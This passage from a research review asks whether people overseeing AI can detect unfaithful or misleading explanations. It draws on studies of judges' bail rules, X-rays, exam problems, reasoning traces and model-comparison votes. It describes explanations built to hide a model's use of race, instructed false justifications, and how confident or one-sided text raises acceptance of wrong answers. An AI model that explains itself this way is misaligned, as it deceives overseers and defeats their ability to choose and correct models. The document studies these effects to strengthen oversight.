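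It is still plausible that people use a faithfulness score at least when they have nothing better. One student relied on the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". Han and colleagues say this focus on faithfulness is correct, because an explanation's content is worth reading only if the explanation is faithful.

But a high faithfulness score alone is a poor reason to recommend a model. A pneumonia model that relies on a metal marker in the X-ray should be rejected, even though an explanation that faithfully highlights the marker would score high. A layperson should therefore pass a high-scoring explanation to a radiologist. An overseer needs to consider the score and the content together, and give credit for a sensible reason only when it is faithful. None of the groups clearly did this, though the doctors on the X-ray task came closest.

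### High scores for misleading reasons

A printed score can help only if it measures the right thing. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built explanations that score very well but hide the most important fact about a model. Their example was bail, where American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. By law, judges should do so only if they believe the defendant will not flee or commit another crime, which a model can try to predict from records.

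The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 recorded facts such a model should and should not use. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and they most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the other two, and was right 83.3% of the time. One of its rules classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

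They also built three explanations of this model. Each is a short set of if-then rules, which a program chose to be simple and to reproduce the model's predictions. For the misleading ones, the researchers excluded rules that mentioned race or gender. For one of these, they also made the program favor rules that mentioned the facts students wanted to see. 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

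| Version | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agrees with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between the versions that mention race and gender and those that don't is far too large to be chance. The students' written reasons confirm that race and gender determined their choices, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

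As in the study with doctors, participants judged one model at a time, and none saw a model that really did use only jail records and missed court dates. The result still suggests that an overseer comparing explanations would have had no reason to prefer such a model, because its explanation could have given the same rules as the last explanation in the table.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that even perfect agreement with a model's outputs does not guarantee that an explanation names the inputs the model uses. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁, which it is allowed to use, and x₂, which it is not, and the two are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is "the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0". The explanation predicts the model's output every time, but the model never uses x₁.

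Real data rarely contain two identical facts, so a second theorem covers the approximate case. Let L be the share of cases on which the best explanation that may mention any fact disagrees with the real model. Let ε_R be the share on which the best model without the forbidden facts disagrees with the real one. Let ε_A be the extra disagreement from also keeping those facts out of the explanation of that cleaner model. Then there is an acceptable-looking explanation that disagrees with the real model on at most L + 2ε_R + ε_A of cases. If all three quantities are 1%, this misleading explanation agrees with the real model on at least 96% of cases. The main requirement is a small ε_R, which means that the permitted facts carry nearly the same information as the forbidden ones. This is common. For example, a postcode often reveals a lot about race.

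Whether a score reveals this depends on the inputs used to calculate it. In the example with two inputs, the explanation agrees with the model on 100% of real cases, but agreement would fall to 50% on made-up cases where x₁ and x₂ were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative. The F-score in the study with doctors uses altered inputs, so it could expose the trick if the alterations separate the two facts. An overseer who sees "98% faithful" on a product should therefore ask which cases the number comes from.

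Exploring the model seemed to help more than a single explanation did. The remaining six students could view different explanations with an interactive tool that can show, for instance, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is close to the 9.1% among students who saw its real rules, though six people is a very small sample.

### When readers have to infer faithfulness

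Without a score, readers have to look for signs that something is wrong with an explanation. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested a case where the signs were fairly obvious. They trained three classifiers to detect offensive tweets, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and, for one trained on reversed labels, 3%. Each classifier came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. The faithful highlights marked the four words that mattered most to the classifier. Those words alone reproduced its decision at least 97% of the time, compared with 72–77% for four random words.

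The study had 286 valid participants. Each labelled 15 tweets alone, labelled the same tweets again with the help of one classifier, and then filled in a questionnaire about trust. The study measured trust in a single model.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

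Faithfulness affected reported trust only for the medium-accuracy classifier, and even there participants trusted it no more with faithful highlights than with none. Accuracy mattered more. Participants trusted every version of a better classifier more than every version of a worse one, probably because they had just labelled the tweets themselves and could see the mistakes. Faithful explanations didn't raise trust in the worst classifier, which is reassuring, but an overseer who can check every answer has little need for explanations.

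The random highlights were also implausible, so participants who trusted the medium classifier less may just have noticed that it highlighted meaningless words. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful, which is the most important case for this question.

They also measured behaviour, with quite different results. When the best classifier was wrong, people switched from a correct label to its incorrect one 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. This classifier made only about one mistake per participant, so the numbers are noisy, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous. Still, the results suggest that faithful explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. People who saw no highlights reported the most trust in this classifier but were the least likely to switch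 to its incorrect label.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested plausible explanations that had no faithfulness at all, but compared them with no explanation rather than with faithful ones. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half of the participants also read reasons that ChatGPT had written around a random line of the lyrics. Some of these reasons praised the singer's delivery. An attentive reader could have recognised them as false, because the AI had supposedly seen only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

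People who read these bogus reasons were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the group given explanations was already better at the task before seeing any predictions (70% correct versus 63%), so neither difference is well established. If both are real, a survey of trust would mislead a developer about how bogus reasons affect people's choices.

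### False reasons, side by side and alone

People usually choose a model by comparing it with others, and comparison seems to make them more sensitive to false reasons. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses. Some included reasoning before the headline, some included it afterwards, and some included a false justification that the researchers had instructed the model to give. In another version, the assistant said only that it had thought carefully.

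Participants first rated each response separately. Ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5, and the kind of justification made no significant difference to how sensible or useful people found the response or how much they trusted the assistant (p = 0.60 for trust). Clear differences appeared when participants then ranked the responses side by side by trustworthiness. Deliberately false justifications ranked below ordinary ones but above the response that gave no justification and just mentioned careful thought.

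The ranking doesn't show that people detected unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the ordinary justifications matched the models' reasoning, and they call this assumption a key limitation. The ordinary justifications may have been unfaithful too, in which case people were choosing between two kinds of unfaithful text. A model that has to invent a false reason may also write a less relevant or coherent one, and participants did complain about irrelevant information and odd metaphors. The simplest explanation for the ranking is that the false justifications were less plausible.

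A ranking forces people to separate responses they might consider nearly equal, so it can exaggerate weak preferences. But an overseer who has to pick one model is also forced to choose, so weak preferences that don't show up in a satisfaction survey can decide which model is picked. The preferences in this study had little to do with quality, since the headlines were about equally close to the real ones for almost every kind of justification.

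Experts who saw a printed score knew which explanations were unfaithful but gave this little weight. People without a score reacted to explanations that looked wrong. They could catch random highlights and clumsy lies this way, but they would miss a false reason that sounds right, such as the lower-lobe opacity Model B cited.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

People might detect unfaithful reasoning if they read carefully and had an incentive to get it right. They would need to be able to tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace influenced a later one, and *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can.

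Their definition of influence is a counterfactual test. Take a question q and the sentences s₁, s₂, … of the trace. To find out whether sentence s_c influenced a later sentence s_t, delete s_c, keep everything else before s_t, and let the model M write the next sentence again. If the new sentence means something different from s_t, then s_c influenced it:

s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c).

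The model always picked its most probable next word, so random variation could not explain a change. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the cases in between.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and dealt with school arithmetic problems that the models always solved. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw a hint, which was the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. The best performers earned a bonus.

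On average, people chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably guess that the target depends on the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model can get that number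 from the question itself.

The same example shows a limit of the test. Deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the model would probably still have reached 540 metres. Participants who missed the influence of "Hmm" may still have understood why the answer is 540. So the 29% shows that people can't follow how one sentence of a trace leads to another, but it isn't direct evidence that they would fail to notice when a trace leaves out the real reason for an answer, such as a hospital marking. Noticing such an omission seems even harder, though, because the reason isn't in the trace.

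Accuracy also depended on the model. People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing, so their intuitions about Qwen3's traces misled them. Overseers could use such a difference to choose between models if they could sense it. Levy and colleagues did not ask participants which model's traces seemed easier to understand, so we don't know whether people can sense it.

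Aziz (2026) asked people about faithfulness more directly in a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight participants rated explanations of 100 decisions about hate speech. They saw a classifier's label alone, or one of three kinds of explanation written by a GPT model. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (r below 0.03).

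The lack of correlation is weak evidence about whether people can recognise faithful explanations, because the measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. It compares each explanation with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for a label. Those words show why people consider a post hateful, but the classifier may have relied on different ones.

Two other findings of the thesis don't depend on that measure. Participants trusted wrong classifications 96–98% as much as correct ones. Adding numerical scores for each word's importance, from the SHAP tool, raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, possibly because participants took the numbers as a sign that the explanation came from inside the model. The thousands of ratings came from only eight people, so these results are less precise than they look.

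### Traces that carry over to other models

Some evidence also suggests that readers' preferences reflect a real property of reasoning traces. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's trace, removed any sentence that stated the answer, and inserted the rest into other models as if it were their own reasoning. They measured how often different models reached the same answer from the same trace. On a set of clinical calculations, agreement rose from 25% without a trace to as much as 66% with a shared one.

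Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated traces from four sources on clarity, ease of following, and their own confidence that they had understood the reasoning, and ranked the traces from most to least understandable. Traces that carried over better to other models got better ratings. Answer accuracy was also related to the ratings, but less strongly. Four sources are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers who ran the study say the result should be treated with caution.

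The finding that people misread traces is compatible with their preference for traces that other models can use. The arithmetic study tested what people know about the model that wrote the trace, while carrying over depends on how the trace affects whoever reads it next. A clear argument can lead five models to the same answer even if it had nothing to do with how the first model found that answer.

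The shared traces also made models agree on the same wrong answers, so a trace that carries over to other models is not necessarily correct. When Pal and colleagues trained a small model further with reinforcement learning, agreement among other models given its traces rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.30.

The most relevant comparison for someone choosing a model is between GPT-OSS-20B, which answered 43% of the clinical questions correctly, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which answered 41%, a negligible difference on 100 questions. Readers rated DAPO's traces significantly clearer. An overseer who chose by clarity would have picked DAPO and gained nothing in accuracy. Nobody measured the traces' faithfulness, so the overseer could not have known whether the clearer ones were also more faithful.

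## Whether a justification helps people reject wrong answers

Readers who can't tell whether a justification is faithful may still benefit from it if justifications for wrong answers look worse than those for right ones. Several experiments have tested whether justifications help in this way. Almost all of them measured whether people accept individual answers, but in one, doctors also ranked the models they had worked with.

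### Better judgement or more acceptance

Suppose an overseer sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones without justifications, and accepts 60 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. The developer then adds justifications, and the overseer accepts 75 of the right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many wrong answers the overseer now accepts. If that number falls to 35, the justifications have helped the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones. If it rises to 66, they have only made the overseer more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

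Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two effects. It assumes that every answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and that the reader accepts everything above some threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means that the reader accepts more answers of every kind. The formulas are:

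d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Hits are the share of right answers the reader accepts, and false alarms are the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The overseer in the example starts with a d′ of 0.25 and a c of −0.13. Accepting 75 right answers and 35 wrong ones would raise d′ to 1.06 and leave c almost unchanged. Accepting 75 right answers and 66 wrong ones would leave d′ at 0.26 and lower c to −0.54. In small samples a share can be 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds half a case to each count when it applies these formulas to people who check AI-assisted work.

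*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies usually report accuracy or agreement with the AI, and that these figures can hide a change in the threshold. In the example, the overseer judges 55% of the answers correctly before becoming easier to convince and 54.5% after, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect.

A low criterion for accepting answers can be reasonable. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. But an overseer who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones (a d′ near zero) accepts a bad model's answers about as often as a good model's, whatever their criterion.

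### Exam problems that people could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task where people would need the explanations. The problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and the participants had only finished high school. They could follow an argument about physics or calculus but probably couldn't solve the problems on their own. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

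Participants were split into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of those traces. The fourth read a one-sided justification, which argued that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided one, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of justification.

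In the table below, the acceptance rates are the published ones, and d′ and c are calculations from them.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
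| Two-sided justification | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the answers could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. All four kinds of text came with a higher d′, which measures how well people make that distinction. The two-sided justification raised d′ without changing the criterion, which measures how inclined people are to accept an answer whether or not it is right. The trace raised d′ by about as much but also made people more inclined to accept answers. The one-sided justification increased that inclination the most, and it was the only text with which people accepted more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

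Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided justifications "persuasive but not informative", which seems inconsistent with their own figures for traces. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising the acceptance of wrong ones, so they must have contained some useful information. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided text led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the trace summary did both too.

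Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern in false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% with one-sided justifications, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided justifications. They suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it. This is probably right, but it means that every kind of explanation reduced false trust.

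The study is too small to rank the four kinds of text. If every judgement counts as independent, each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.36. People were almost equally accurate with traces (60.5%) and two-sided justifications (60.4%). In the researchers' own analysis, people were more accurate with two-sided justifications than with no explanation (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided justifications (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in that analysis.

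### When reasons mainly lower the criterion

A larger experiment found less benefit from explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered first and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table gives the share of people whose final answer matched Theta's, again with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

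| What Theta provided | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ result from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Agreement in this study therefore also reflects people's own beliefs, and the d′ values aren't directly comparable with those for the exam problems.

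Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Most of this was a change in the criterion, meaning that people became more willing to agree overall. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose by 0.17, but this is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw only its answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw an explanation.

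*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports an even clearer case of more confidence without better judgement. People read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence, which readers did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

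Under the usual assumptions, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), which is about 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models therefore had a good deal of information about their own mistakes that their explanations did not convey. These were older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and newer ones may write more informative explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident in an answer after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's certainty. The longer explanations did not appear to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without an explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

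Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation for a quarter of the X-rays. For the rest, it gave a written explanation, a map that shaded the important regions, or both.

The doctors' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions. This pattern is what one would expect if the text had lowered the doctors' criterion for accepting the AI's advice.

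### What helps people catch a mistake

People notice some flaws in a justification. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one explanation of an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers had edited an error into some of the explanations. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

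People wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the clean explanations. They reported one in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details and 39.4% of those that left out an important step. If a hit now means reporting a real error, d′ is 1.51 for contradictions, 1.44 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. These values are much higher than those for the exam problems, but the task was easier. The researchers had inserted the errors and told people to look for them, whereas a justification of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw.

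Omissions, the errors people missed most often, were also the most common errors in explanations from six real models. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who saw an explanation without errors (4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed an error agreed less (3.30).

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment with Theta. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the nine wrong answers with consistent explanations. The three questions may also have differed from the other nine in other ways.

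A confident tone may hide errors. Park and colleagues found that people reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording such as "might" and "possibly", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. They conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. These rates average 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation and far below the 58% average for flawed ones, so they seem to include clean explanations. If so, confident wording may just have made people less willing to report an error in any explanation, which is a change in the criterion. (Automated judges can shift in the same way: a prompt that targeted omissions raised their detection rate from 79% to 90%, but it also raised false alarms from 20% to 50%.)

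Evidence from outside the explanation seems to help more. Sources were the only addition that made people agree with Theta more when it was right and less when it was wrong. With sources alone, d′ rose by about 0.5 and the criterion hardly changed. Most people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who did were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were given links but opened none. Careful people may click more, which would explain part of this gap. The links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that useless sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

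The X-ray study found something similar when text and a map appeared together. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained about the film, rather than how faithful it was to the model. When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, doctors were 7.1 points more accurate with text and a map than with text alone. Good text explanations made doctors about 10% more likely to agree with wrong advice than no explanation did. Doctors may spot a poor explanation more easily when they can compare the text with a picture.

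A model's answer can also include a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the responses from their second experiment to simulate a model that writes "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve because they didn't know enough to find a better one. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. An overseer who only has to choose a model could still benefit from stated confidence, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one.

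### The explanations people prefer

People don't necessarily prefer the explanations that help them judge answers. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

This result goes against the hope that overseers will reward faithfulness. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided justifications for another model's answers, so the justifications could match that model's reasoning only by chance. The traces may also have been unfaithful, but they came from the model that gave the answers.

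We can also use the published percentages to reconstruct how often people accepted answers whose explanations they rated helpful or unhelpful. When they rated a trace helpful, they had accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they rated it unhelpful, they had accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. So people who felt they understood the model hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With two-sided justifications they rated helpful, they had accepted 73% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. People gave these ratings after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to agree with it.

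Quality ratings in the experiment with Theta were also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When answers came with explanations but no sources, people rated the justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

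The rankings in the X-ray study come closest to model selection. Kayser and colleagues told the doctors that they were using four different AI models, although the same classifier produced all the advice. Afterwards, 40.0% of the doctors ranked the model with text and a map first, 38.9% the model with text alone, 14.4% the one without explanations and 6.7% the one with a map alone. On average, they thought the map model was 17% less accurate than the text model. The researchers had made all four equally accurate, so the doctors could not have picked a less accurate one. But they did favour text over maps, and text alone led them to make more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

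Choosing the model whose answers people accept most often would not solve the problem. If a model is right a share p of the time, the share of its answers that people accept is p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. At the rates from the exam study, people would accept 60.4% of answers from a model that is always right but gives no justifications. They would accept 61.2% from a model that gives one-sided justifications, even if it were right only 20% of the time. People would probably notice a model this inaccurate after a while, so the rates wouldn't hold for long. Still, when d′ is this low, a persuasive style can easily affect acceptance more than accuracy does.

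### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most clearly about whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. Explanations had this effect in the experiment with Theta, and the doctors who saw text alone did worse when the advice was wrong. Traces did not have this effect in the exam study, and the bogus explanations of Eurovision predictions that ChatGPT wrote for Spillner and colleagues did not either.

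In the Eurovision study, people rarely changed their answer after seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched 11% of the time, whether or not they saw an explanation. When it was wrong, they switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without, a difference too small to matter in a study of this size. The researchers suspect that people become attached to their first choice.

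Little evidence suggests that people resisted because they noticed flaws in the explanations. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, ten called the explanations plausible to some degree and only two called them implausible. Nobody mentioned that some explanations contained information the AI could not have had. People who see the AI's answer before choosing their own have no earlier choice to defend, and might have been easier to persuade.

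The evidence people can check also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim. 64% of participants opened both passages every time, and explanations did not increase over-reliance. Some participants used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. By contrast, Theta's explanations often appeared without sources, and most people ignored the sources when they were there.

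Explanations seem to matter most to people who can't judge an answer on their own. In the exam study, people who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided justification and 58.9% with a trace. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. The 80.0% figure is rough because there were few such cases.

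The studies also measure different things. Someone can report an error in an explanation and still accept the answer, or accept an answer they already believed. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested several ways of presenting reasoning on 50 people and found that preference, success at checking answers and well-placed trust did not go together.

Explanations may have helped so little in some studies because of how the models produced them. Theta's explanations came from asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also had the models choose an answer before explaining it, and the X-ray model wrote its text to fit a finding it had already predicted. A model explaining an answer already chosen will probably write something similar whether the answer is right or wrong, so readers have little to help them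 tell the difference. A trace written before the answer can include signs of confusion, failed attempts and doubts. The exam study is consistent with this, since d′ was somewhat higher for traces than for one-sided justifications, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Repeating the study with several hundred people per group would show whether the difference is real.

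## Confidence, length and style in votes between models

Public comparison sites have collected far more judgements than any of the experiments described so far. On a typical site, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses everyone's votes to rank the models. The best-known site, Arena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

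Sites where people vote between models are the largest case of people selecting models by their answers. People vote on the whole answer, so their votes are only indirect evidence about rationales. The votes can still show how much people reward qualities, such as a confident tone, that make a reason more plausible without making it more faithful.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In an early experiment, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied confidence directly. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or assertive and persuasive, or to use either simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness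 and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers for errors themselves.

The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers where the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
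| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers missed most of the errors, although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. An overseer relying on the crowd's error counts would therefore have picked the assertive answers. Complex language didn't mislead the workers in the same way, since both they and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones.

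The researchers' percentages are rough because they seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction (12.5% is 6 of 48, and 24.6% is 14 of 57), so the difference between cautious and assertive answers could be chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowd is much larger. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased.

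Rated quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The first figure probably overstates the effect of a confident tone, because raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and good answers tend to be persuasive. The hidden instructions given to the models provide better evidence. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive instruction raised ratings slightly.

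An overall score can also fail to reflect errors that people notice. In a related experiment with 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Scores reflected errors more closely when the same people had first checked for specific kinds of error.

### From votes to a ranking

Most comparison sites use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength θ. The greater the difference between two models' strengths, the more often the stronger one should win. A computer program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. To separate style from strength, the site adds one more term:

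logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B)

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Here s measures one aspect of an answer's style, such as its length, and γ is the advantage from one extra unit of s.

Suppose model A is 0.10 weaker than model B but one unit ahead in style, and γ is 0.25. The right-hand side is −0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15, so A wins 53.7% of the votes. If both models wrote in the same style, the right-hand side would be −0.10, and A would win 47.5%. A ranking without the style term would put A 0.15 ahead of B. On the scale that many sites use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, A would be rated 26 points above B despite being 17 points weaker.

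The program can estimate γ because people compare the same two models on many questions, and A's answer is longer on some and B's on others. If the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, γ will be positive. But we can't tell from the votes whether people liked the length itself or the useful content in the extra text.

The γ in the example is realistic. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length. Length is measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

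LMSYS warns that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that these corrections can't separate the two effects. Style control may therefore lower the ratings of models that give useful reasons, as well as those of models that pad their answers.

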